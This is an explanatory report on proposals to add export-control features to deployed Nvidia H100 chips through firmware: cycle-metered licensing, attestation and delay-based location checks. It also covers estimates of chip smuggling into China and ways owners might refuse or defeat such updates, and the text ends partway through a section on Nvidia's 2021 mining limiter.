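# Adding governance features to deployed AI chips through firmware updates

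## What is being proposed, and why use firmware instead of new chips?

AI accelerators are processors for training and running AI models. The best known is the H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) from the American company Nvidia. An H100 depends on firmware, the low-level code stored on or beside the chip that starts it and controls its basic functions. Nvidia writes this code, signs it cryptographically and can issue a new version long after selling the chip. Since 2024, researchers have proposed using such updates to add features that serve governments more than owners. An update might stop a chip from working without a current permit, let it prove to a remote inspector which code it is running, or help to show which country it is in. Security features like these are usually called hardware-enabled mechanisms, whether they are added by an update or built into the silicon.

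The purpose is mostly to enforce US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs them, restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, mainly to target China. These rules apply at the point of sale. An exporter has to consider the buyer and the destination, and in many cases has to obtain a licence first. After the sale, the chip works for years for whoever holds it. A legal buyer in Malaysia or Thailand can resell it to a broker, who can ship it to China, where it will run as it did before. Moving a legally sold chip to an unauthorised country or user is called diversion.

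Checks at the point of sale can miss a great deal. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes a Bangkok firm that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. Chips are also hard to find after they are sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it located about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. The other 50,000 may have been in storage all along, but checking required staff to visit buildings and count chips,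 in some cases years after the sale.

### How many chips escape the controls

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best-documented estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent measures computing speed, so one newer, faster chip counts as more than one.) The median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries, which US rules generally permitted at the time.

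Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. On the supply side, it listed indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 that allege diversion. The alleged diversions total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of them from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI then lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. On the demand side, it multiplied the number of grey-market vendors in China by the volume each might plausibly sell, which gave a median of about 700,000.

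Most of the supply-side uncertainty comes from one input, the share of diversion that has been discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10 to 80 per cent in the main text but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The lower bound of 300,000 also warrants caution. Epoch AI calls it almost certain that the true figure is higher, yet its own supply-side model allows for 180,000. The combined interval is narrower partly because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, which reduces the spread even without new information.

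Other estimates are broadly similar, but they are not fully independent, so they add less support than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The ChinaTalk estimate started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of its demand-side method from CNAS.

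*No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the commercial research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher and more recent figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to up to 1.5 million chips, which works out at a kilowatt per chip. SemiAnalysis relies partly on private data. Its public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it first sent the server, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears in China's imports from Taiwan but not in Taiwan's exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found a similar gap on the Malaysian leg. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while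 Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. These gaps suggest smuggling, but they are not counts of AI chips because, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge, the customs category also covers ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China.

Nvidia long disputed that smuggling mattered. In October 2026 it was still calling smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. On 3 December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The remaining dispute is over how much smuggling happens, and Epoch AI's range, though wide, is still the most useful estimate.

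### One H100 from power-on to running

The changes a firmware update could make to a chip that has already left the factory depend on what happens just after someone switches the chip on.

The H100 uses secure boot, which means it will run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. The firmware is stored in a separate memory, and a small security controller reads it and checks where it came from before the GPU may load it. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 on this check.

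This kind of signature uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers, called keys. Nvidia keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the firmware file. The public key can confirm that the signature matches the file, but it cannot produce a new signature. If an owner changes even a single bit of the file, perhaps to delete a restriction, the check fails and the GPU does not start. Only the manufacturer can therefore deliver the governance features. The private key is so valuable because anyone who stole it could sign their own firmware.

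Secure boot alone does not stop an owner who dislikes a new firmware version from reinstalling the old one, because the old version's signature is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that can only go up and that stores the lowest version number the chip will accept. Suppose the counter is at 6 and Nvidia issues version 7 with a licensing rule. Installing version 7 does not by itself block version 6. Someone must also advance the counter to 7, after which the chip will not load version 6, even though its signature is still valid.

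The counter needs memory that the chip's owner cannot reset. Ordinary flash memory is unsuitable because someone with the right equipment can write an earlier state back into it. A common solution is the eFuse, a bit on the chip that can be changed only once. Each fuse burned raises the count by one. Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. He infers from the H100's product brief that the chip must have some kind of secure memory, because rollback protection would not work without it, but he could not establish from public documents how much of it is free.

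Once the firmware has passed these checks, the GPU starts and can take on work. It can also perform attestation, which means producing a report about its identity and firmware and signing it with a private key held inside the chip. The manufacturer keeps a record of each device's public key, so a regulator can confirm remotely that the report came from a particular H100 and that nobody altered it on the way. To show that the chip cannot go back to older firmware, the report must include the value of the rollback counter as well as the current firmware version. Petrie was not sure that existing reports include the counter value, and hoped that Nvidia could add it.

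Attestation provides information about a chip but doesn't restrict it, so a chip with a damning report computes just as fast as one with a clean report. A licensing rule, by contrast, would be part of the firmware and could halt the chip. Secure boot and rollback protection would keep the rule in place once an owner had installed the update and advanced the counter, but they wouldn't make the owner do either.

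### The proposals of 2024

The idea of using these parts for export control grew out of an invitation from BIS to propose technical mechanisms that could support its chip rules. Petrie attributes the invitation to the original rule of October 2022, while CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) places it in the revision of October 2023. The CNAS reference is probably more reliable, since it gives the section of the rule.

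Two replies appeared in January 2024. One was a working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Its subtitle includes the phrase "technical solutions to exempt items" that would otherwise fall under classification numbers 3A090 and 4A090, the entries in the US control list for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. The word "exempt" suggests a bargain in which a chip with good enough internal controls might escape controls on its sale. Petrie credits the RAND paper and the CNAS report with proposing offline licensing, a scheme in which a chip stops working unless its owner supplies a signed permit for a fixed amount of use, with no network connection needed. He describes both as broad overviews that did not work out a specific design. The detailed plan for delivering offline licensing to chips already in use is his own.

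The CNAS report recommended a similar bargain, in which the Commerce Department would promise chip companies future access to export markets if they built in a specified set of security features. This would pay for the research without public money. The report's long-term design relies on new hardware. Every high-performance data centre chip would have a hardened security module that stopped the chip from working unless its firmware was valid and, where the rules required an operating licence, the licence was current. CNAS observed that much of this already exists in commercial products. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to verify that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised.

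CNAS acknowledged that the designers of these commercial versions did not usually plan for a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a smuggler's customer. It therefore proposed three stages. The first would use firmware as an early form of operating licence on exported chips, which CNAS presented as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion. The second would use chips that show lasting evidence of tampering, which would suffice wherever inspectors could visit from time to time. The third would use chips that resist tampering altogether, which would make visits less necessary.

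Later advocates have sometimes expected firmware to do more than this. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states can use firmware updates, with no physical redesign, to make chips verify their surroundings and lock themselves if someone tampers with them. Verifying surroundings may be feasible to some degree, but the tampering claim is harder to accept for chips already in use. Firmware can respond to a signal, and it might compare several of a chip's internal clocks and halt when they disagree, but it cannot add a sensor that the board lacks or a seal that breaks when someone opens the case. CNAS seems right to have treated tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing as the main technical challenge for hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more modest about results. It expects firmware to reduce the number of working smuggled chips and does not offer it as a full replacement for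 export controls.

### How long each route would take

The main argument for firmware is that it could be ready sooner than new chips. In an April 2024 paper, Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about 3 months to develop and a more robust version about 6. In the best case, the update could reach both new and previously sold chips within 12 months. He estimated 2 to 4 years for a sturdier version built into new chips, citing CNAS. The CNAS summary has a slightly different range of 18 months to 4 years for leading firms to achieve adequate hardware security.

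The firmware figures are rough estimates by one author, Petrie, who had no access to the internal design of any AI chip and said that the development time was hard to judge without it. He was optimistic mainly because Nvidia had restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards in 2021. That restriction had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a licensing rule only has to count clock cycles and stop at a limit, so it should be simpler to write. The comparison is a sensible guide to the difficulty of the code but a weaker one to the testing required, and a mistake in firmware that can halt a data centre would be expensive.

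New chips take longer to develop than firmware, and they would leave the chips already sold unchanged. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. An update could in principle reach any of those chips that has the right security features and a willing owner. Firmware might also make a later move to hardware easier. Petrie proposed that the firmware and hardware versions use the same permit format, so that a regulator could set up its approval process for the firmware and keep it for the hardware.

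By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after that paper, no release of such licensing firmware had become public. The estimates could still be right, because they assumed that a manufacturer would decide to begin, and there is no public sign that one has. Nvidia has instead introduced a reporting tool, Fleet Intelligence, and announced at the start of December that neoclouds, a type of cloud provider, would have to use it if they were outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) describes this as a way to verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for BIS audits, and does not mention a permit that a chip would need in order to run.

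## How would licensing, attestation and location checks work on an H100?

Licensing is the most demanding of the three features, because the firmware has to halt the chip and prevent the owner from easily restarting it. Petrie aimed for the simplest design that would do this. It switches a chip on or off without distinguishing AI training from other work, and measures use in clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor. Every AI chip can count its cycles, and they track running time closely enough to support a simple rule.

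A licence in this design is a small file that contains the number of permitted cycles, the ID of one chip and a licence number. The regulator signs it with its own private key, separate from Nvidia's. The firmware contains the matching public key, so secure boot prevents an owner from replacing it.

### What the chip does with a licence

Once secure boot has finished, the licensing code looks for a licence in the chip's storage and works through these steps:

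1. The chip compares the device ID in the licence with its own. Without this check, an owner could copy one licence to thousands of chips.
2. It checks that the licence number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that nobody can use the same file twice.
3. It verifies the regulator's signature and rejects an absurd allowance, such as a negative one.
4. If the licence passes, the chip records the licence number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a usage meter. The owner can then use the chip normally.
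5. The meter counts down as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it shows an error and refuses to compute until someone supplies one.

An owner can get licences by emailing device IDs to the regulator and loading the files it sends back, which suits data centres that keep their machines off the internet. Petrie also suggests storing several licences on each chip so that a long job doesn't stop halfway. The strictest response to an expired licence is to halt the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also describes a milder response, in which the chip keeps running at reduced capacity. The paper cites a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to use certain functions of a chip.

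### How long the licences would last

Petrie's example licence permits 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 6.4 days on a chip running at an assumed 1.8 GHz, or 1.8 billion cycles a second. The assumed speed is close to the top speed of 1.785 GHz that Nvidia (2024) gives for the H100 NVL, a version of the chip on a plug-in card. At the card's base speed of 1.08 GHz, the licence would last 10.7 days.

The record of used licences is a tighter constraint. Because each licence number has to exceed the last, the chip needs to remember only one rising number. Petrie proposes keeping it in spare eFuses, the same one-way memory that can hold a rollback counter. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 spare fuses and 6.4-day licences would keep a chip running for about 21 months, after which it could never accept another. To get five years of use from those 100 fuses, each licence would have to last about 18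 days. Petrie's guess that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits leaves a wide range of outcomes:

| Spare fuses | Total running time with 6.4-day licences | Licence length needed for five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 days | 6 months |
| 100 | 21 months | 18 days |
| 500 | 8.8 years | 4 days |

Longer licences use up the fuses more slowly but weaken the control, because a smuggled chip works until its current licence and any stored ones run out. A chip with only ten spare fuses might therefore give a smuggler half a year of computing.

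Restarts make the fuse shortage worse. In Petrie's basic design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its licence and has to burn another fuse when it restarts. The five-year figure therefore assumes that nobody switches the chip off before a licence runs out. A chip with 100 fuses that restarted once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years, however much use each licence allowed.

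Petrie proposes a different arrangement for chips without secure memory to spare. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing some random data. The owner sends this to the regulator, whose server can sign it immediately if the chip has prior approval. The chip accepts the signed reply, runs for a set number of operations and then generates a new request. An old reply won't work because it contains the wrong random data, so the chip doesn't have to remember which licences it has used, and owners can't stockpile them. However, the regulator would have to answer every time a chip restarted, and an outage there could leave approved customers with idle machines. Given the fuse arithmetic, this version looks more practical for an H100 unless Nvidia can show that the chip has several hundred fuses free.

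### What public documents establish about the H100

According to Nvidia's product brief, the CEC, the small controller that carries out the card's secure-boot check, provides "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Key revocation lets the manufacturer withdraw trust from a signing key, for example if the key is stolen. The CEC also supports remote attestation and can receive firmware updates without going through the server's main operating system.

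Petrie concludes from the brief that the H100 has every feature he considers essential. His inference about secure memory is sound for the rollback counter but weaker for licence records, since the brief does not specify how much spare memory there is or whether code on the GPU could write to memory in the CEC.

An older notice, Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, helps a little with the second question. In it, Nvidia told customers that it would sell some cards from its previous generation, Ampere, without the CEC because of a supply shortage. Those cards lost firmware attestation, key revocation and the separate update route but kept secure boot and rollback protection, so rollback protection on Ampere did not depend on the CEC. If the same is true of the H100, licensing code might be able to use suitable memory, although the size of that memory would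 still be unknown.

Most of the evidence on rollback concerns individual cards, while large AI clusters often use HGX boards, which carry eight GPUs each. For HGX boards with Hopper chips (the H100's generation), Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns users of its confidential-computing features that returning from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This may mean that the hardware blocks the change or only that Nvidia won't help anyone who tries it. It at least suggests that Nvidia already issues updates it does not expect customers to undo.

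Nvidia has also added a security function to the H100 after sale. The chip reached the market in late 2022, but software support for confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it, arrived only in July 2023, according to Edgeless Systems, a company that works with the technology. Nvidia said in its announcement of the feature that it had needed to write new secure firmware, and it listed a minimum firmware version. This is a closer parallel to licensing than the cryptocurrency limits on gaming cards, because it involved the same chip and the same security hardware. But Nvidia had designed the H100's silicon for confidential computing from the start, and nobody outside the company knows whether the silicon has what licensing would need.

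Researchers differ on how far to trust the H100's existing security features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) agrees that H100s appear to have rollback protection, but says the current version is probably not secure enough and that new chips could be necessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says modified firmware could make existing accelerators require occasional authorisation, given substantial help from chip designers. It adds that this help need not come from the main designer, because several manufacturers supply parts of each accelerator. Doing without Nvidia's help seems a distant prospect for the H100, since the code to meter use and halt the chip would most naturally sit in firmware that Nvidia signs.

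The H100's cryptography has been validated at the second of four levels of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, which worked with Nvidia on the validation. This offers some reassurance about the cryptography but doesn't show how many fuses are free.

### What an H100 can attest

A regulator issuing licences would want proof of the firmware version and rollback counter, as well as evidence that owners were using their licences and not saving them in case approvals stopped. Petrie would obtain this evidence through attestation, and much of what that requires already exists on an H100.

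When the chip starts, it measures its firmware by computing a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs a report containing the measurements, and a verifier compares them with reference values that Nvidia publishes for each firmware release. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2025 security study of the system, Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU's fuses, and the chip combines this secret with certain firmware measurements to derive the key that signs the report. Changing that firmware would therefore change the key. A chain of five certificates connects the key to Nvidia.

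Nvidia's newest monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence, uses this process, but not on the H100. The service shows owners the condition of their GPUs across many sites. According to Nvidia's introduction to it, an owner installs a small open-source program on each host computer, the server that contains the GPUs. The program collects data on power, temperature, errors and use, and sends them to Nvidia's cloud. On supported chips, it also requests signed measurements. An Nvidia server checks these against the reference values daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. The service works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers attestation only on the last two.

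The H100 is still capable of attestation. Nvidia documents signed reports for the H100 as part of its confidential-computing mode, and Intel (2026) lists the H100 among the chips its verification service can attest, singly or in groups. But the H100's report is part of a start-up sequence that the chip follows with confidential computing switched on, and the server needs a compatible AMD or Intel processor. Fleet Intelligence, by contrast, is meant to monitor machines in everyday operation, whatever software they run. Nvidia does not explain why it left Hopper out, but this dependence on a special mode is a plausible reason.

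In confidential mode, an H100 can prove that it is a genuine Nvidia GPU and that its firmware and driver match approved versions. This attestation does not cover where the chip is or what its owner is computing. Nvidia measured the encrypted link between processor and GPU at roughly 4 gigabytes per second, which slows jobs that move a lot of data, although raw computing speed stays about the same. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) adds that full confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, because an attacker might use them to infer what the chip is doing. A licence meter that relied on those counters would need another source of readings. An owner could perhaps turn the mode on just for an inspection, but this requires resetting the GPU, which interrupts its work.

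For an H100 in ordinary use, Fleet Intelligence can report temperatures and errors but cannot supply signed proof of the chip's identity. It also cannot stop a chip of any generation. The program is read-only, does not change the host's configuration and runs on the server, outside the GPU's firmware. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not said which models its new requirement for cloud companies outside the United States will cover.

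### Working out location from delay

The leading method of verifying a chip's location uses the time signals take to travel. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs the message and sends it back, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay sets an upper bound on the chip's distance from the landmark.

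Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go out and back, so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometres of distance:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Suppose a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 6 milliseconds. If the signal travels through fibre, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the landmark. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a stricter calculation would use the speed of light in a vacuum. The limit then becomes 900 kilometres and the minimum reply time from Shenzhen about 17 milliseconds, which still rules out Shenzhen.

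The 600-kilometre circle also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so one landmark can rule out China without showing which country the chip is in. Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one, because cables take detours and networks get congested. A chip in Singapore might easily take 26 milliseconds to answer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden place when a measurement fails to rule that out, but they also list false alarms, and the resulting disruption to legitimate users, as an unsolved problem.

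Any time the chip spends preparing its answer also widens the circle. This matters for the method proposed in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), which identifies chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of stored keys, which an attacker might extract. In a test on 24 H200s, later chips of the Hopper generation, the method matched each result to the right GPU 98.8 per cent of the time, or every time when using the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by even 10 milliseconds, the uncertainty in distance would grow by 1,000 kilometres. The method may be useful for confirming a chip's identity, but it is far from being able to replace a quick signed reply for checking location.

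Prototype location checks have run on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report a successful but "rudimentary" prototype. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a bill to require location checks, also mentions working H100 prototypes and claims the method is accurate to about 50 miles. Neither source gives test results, so the prototypes are better evidence that the method can run on an H100 than of its precision there. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, which cites a Reuters report, Nvidia's own version estimates location from delays in reaching Nvidia's servers and uses the chips' confidential-computing features. It was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

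The proposal for location checks comes from *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which found a software-only scheme feasible and fairly cheap. Two later works cite that study for very different costs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a total below $1 million over several years, with several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald give less than $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The higher figures seem safer for planning.

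### How well location checks would perform

The fullest assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They judged methods by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only ping-based checks and physical inspections passed. Satellite positioning, video inspections, inventory software and posting chips back for examination all fell short on security, as Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

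The CSET team compared the two methods that passed in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The scenarios all share the structure of one model, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Still, the result did not depend on a single favourable set of assumptions, and it makes sense that an automated check would cost less per chip than sending someone to look. The team described the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial" and recommended using inspections to follow up the leads it produced.

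CSET was less enthusiastic about the value of those leads. The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News, so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. Even that accuracy is hard to achieve, because 32 kilometres adds only a third of a millisecond to a ping's round trip. The imprecision hardly matters for spotting a chip that has gone from Malaysia to China, but it matters a good deal near a border. A ping also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company renting an H100 in Malaysia would look the same as a local customer.

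A chip also has to be running and connected to respond to a location ping. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings provide no information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, where diversion may already be under way. Pings would not have settled the question of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips if those chips were in storage. A missing response could justify an inspection, but it would not show inspectors where to go.

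Someone also has to run the landmark servers and keep track of where each chip should be. CSET recommends making a single body responsible for checking each chip's location, even after several resales. It also recommends having an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the servers to chip manufacturers. That would probably be quicker to set up, but manufacturers profit from every sale and would be checking whether their own customers had broken the rules.

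## Could owners refuse the update or defeat it?

An owner can refuse the update by not installing it. An H100 already in China will keep running the firmware it arrived with until someone there installs a newer version. Rollback protection doesn't help, because its counter moves only when someone installs the new firmware and advances it. Petrie proposes raising the counter in the factory on new chips and asking the owners of sold chips to raise it themselves. For chips already smuggled into China, this would mean asking the buyers to lock their own hardware.

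Only retrofits have this problem. A new chip can leave the factory with licensing firmware and a counter already raised to block older versions, so its buyer has nothing to go back to. But retrofits are the only way to reach chips already in use. O'Gara and colleagues call them "especially valuable" because factories keep producing chips without governance features while designers work on better ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips already in circulation will keep a significant fraction of the world's computing power outside any hardware governance for a substantial period. An update could shrink that fraction only if owners had a reason to install it.

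### What might persuade an owner

Petrie suggests three ways to get owners to install the update: legal compulsion "if possible", favourable treatment for future purchases, and the warranty. Legal compulsion should work on a large American cloud provider, which has assets and contracts that a court can reach, but it adds little pressure on someone who broke the law to get the chip.

Favourable treatment looks like a stronger incentive. Some buyers benefit from a "presumption of approval", meaning BIS starts by assuming it will grant their export licences. Petrie would let them keep this status only if they updated the chips they already had. AI companies buy new chips constantly, and losing access to the next generation would hurt them far more than loading a licence file every week or so. The threat matters much less to a company set up for a single purchase, and smugglers may well use such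 companies.

Making the update a condition of the warranty is the weakest of the three. Warranties run out, and a three-year warranty on the first H100s would already have ended. Buyers of smuggled chips would also struggle to return faulty ones to Nvidia.

Owners' need for new drivers could put some pressure on them to accept the update. A driver is the software through which a computer controls its GPU, and according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Nvidia typically packages some of the H100's firmware with its drivers. When the driver starts the chip, it sends this firmware to the chip, which checks Nvidia's signature before running it. If Nvidia included the licensing code in this firmware, anyone who installed the new driver would get the licensing rule too.

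This pressure would reach smuggled chips, but it would build slowly. An old driver runs old software just as well as before, and keeping it becomes a problem only when new AI software stops supporting it. The same study ran two driver releases in separate virtual machines on one H100 server, with the same version of firmware stored on all the cards. This suggests that installing a newer driver does not by itself stop an older one from running, so Nvidia might have to extend rollback protection to the firmware inside its drivers. It would also have to give every customer the restricted version, because if American customers could download a driver without the licensing rule, copies would soon reach China.

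Once an owner has installed one update, it is easier to make them install the next. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes firmware with a limited lifetime, tracked by a clock on the device. If the owner has not installed a newer version by the time it expires, the device locks. But the scheme needs a clock that the owner can't set back, and it works only after the owner has voluntarily installed the first update.

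### Compliant owners, resellers and smugglers

A cloud company that follows the rules would probably install the update. Its chips are also among the least likely to end up in China, so the update would mainly be useful if they were stolen.

The update is most useful for chips whose owners may later resell them. Refusing it would attract attention while those owners still want to look legitimate. Once they have installed the firmware and raised the counter, the restriction stays on the chip, so a buyer in China gets a machine that stops working when its licences run out.

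However, a licence specifies a chip but not its location. A dishonest reseller could keep requesting licences for chips it had already sold and forward the files to the new holder, without tampering with anything. Petrie recognises that false applications could keep smuggled chips running, and relies on unannounced inspections to catch this. If inspectors find chips missing, the regulator stops issuing licences for them. Requiring a location check before each new licence would probably catch the fraud sooner and, judging by CSET's simulations, at no greater cost.

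The regulator would also need proof of installation for each chip, because an owner could update only the chips it expected inspectors to see and sell the rest. Suppose a company bought 10,000 H100s and could prove that 9,400 had the new firmware and a raised counter. The other 600 might be broken, in storage or in China. Inspectors would at least know which serial numbers to ask about, but not where those chips were.

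People who already hold smuggled, unlocked chips can ignore a firmware update, and almost nothing would push them to install it except a gradual need for newer drivers. CNAS calls this an openly adversarial setting, in which attackers spend heavily and don't mind being discovered.

### Ways to defeat an installed licence

Petrie's design also has to withstand owners who install the firmware and then try to bypass it. The table pairs the main threats with the proposed defences.

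| Threat | Proposed defence | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| A signed release with a flaw | Testing before release, then a corrected version and a higher rollback counter | One-way memory, and a signed report that includes the counter |
| Reused licences | A record of used licence numbers, or a new random request at each start | Spare one-way memory, or a sound source of random numbers |
| Altered meters | Several readings that must agree, with the rest of the licence forfeited if they don't | Separate meters or clocks |
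| A stolen signing key | Several regulators sign each licence; Nvidia guards its own key | Firmware that checks several signatures, and a way to revoke Nvidia's key |
| Stockpiled licences | Proof that old licences are used up before new ones are issued | Attestation that covers licence use |
| Physical attack | Seals, sensors and inspections | Mostly new parts |

The H100 seems to have the most important of these features, though perhaps not enough spare memory. Other defences are harder to add. Comparing meters, for example, works only if a mismatch has consequences, and honest owners would face them too whenever a reading was wrong. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have nearly three a day. O'Gara and colleagues likewise say that even a low rate of false alerts from tamper sensors could interrupt training.

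An owner could presumably also get around the revocation of a stolen signing key by keeping the chip offline. The chip would not receive the revocation, so it would still accept firmware signed with that key.

Physical attack is the hardest threat for a retrofit to defend against. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that secure boot does not fully resist physical attack. On a device without the right protection, interfering with the power supply can make the signature check accept code it should reject. The H100's confidential computing is meant to protect a customer's data from whoever runs the server, and its threat model excludes sophisticated attacks on the chip package. With licensing, the attacker is the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory and has years to work on it.

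### Why cost per chip matters

With enough money and time, someone will probably unlock one H100. To train a large AI model, a smuggler's customer needs thousands, so what matters is how the cost grows with the number of chips:

cost per chip = cost of finding the attack ÷ number of chips + cost of applying it to each chip

As an invented example, suppose that a software attack and a physical attack each cost $10 million to find. Applying the software attack costs $10 a chip, while applying the physical one costs $5,000 a chip in labour, equipment and ruined chips. For 10,000 chips, the software attack costs $1,010 a chip, including the cost of finding it, and the physical attack costs $6,000. For 100,000 chips, the software attack falls to $110 a chip, while the physical attack still costs $5,100.

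Rohlf (2024), reviewing the RAND and CNAS proposals, notes that a programming error that lets an attacker run any code would defeat every chip with that firmware, whereas extracting a separate secret from each chip could cost far more. He argues that a licensing mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have long-term value, because a state trying to evade export controls would invest much more in breaking it than people invest in unlocking iPhones.

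*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* proposes a lower standard, under which evasion need only cost companies and non-state groups more than compliance, and leave evidence when states attempt it. The paper considers physically editing thousands of chips economically implausible even for a state. The standard suits owners who can choose to comply, but it fits smuggling less well. A buyer in China can't get a licence at any price, so it is fairer to compare the cost of unlocking the chip with the cost of getting the same computing power elsewhere. Evidence of tampering is also of little use if no inspector can enter the building.

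For firmware, then, a flawed signed release is a bigger danger than an attack by a skilled laboratory. One bad release could unlock every chip whose counter still accepts it. Nvidia could publish a correction, but the people exploiting the flaw would be the least likely to install it. Firmware that expires would limit the damage, unless the flaw also disabled the expiry check.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

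Nvidia made a mistake of this kind in 2021. To keep cryptocurrency miners from buying up the GeForce RTX 3060, a $329 gaming card, it limited the card's speed at mining Ethereum, which people then mined with GPUs. According to Notebookcheck, the card could compute 25 million hashes (trial calculations) a second with the limit and 45 to 50 million without it.

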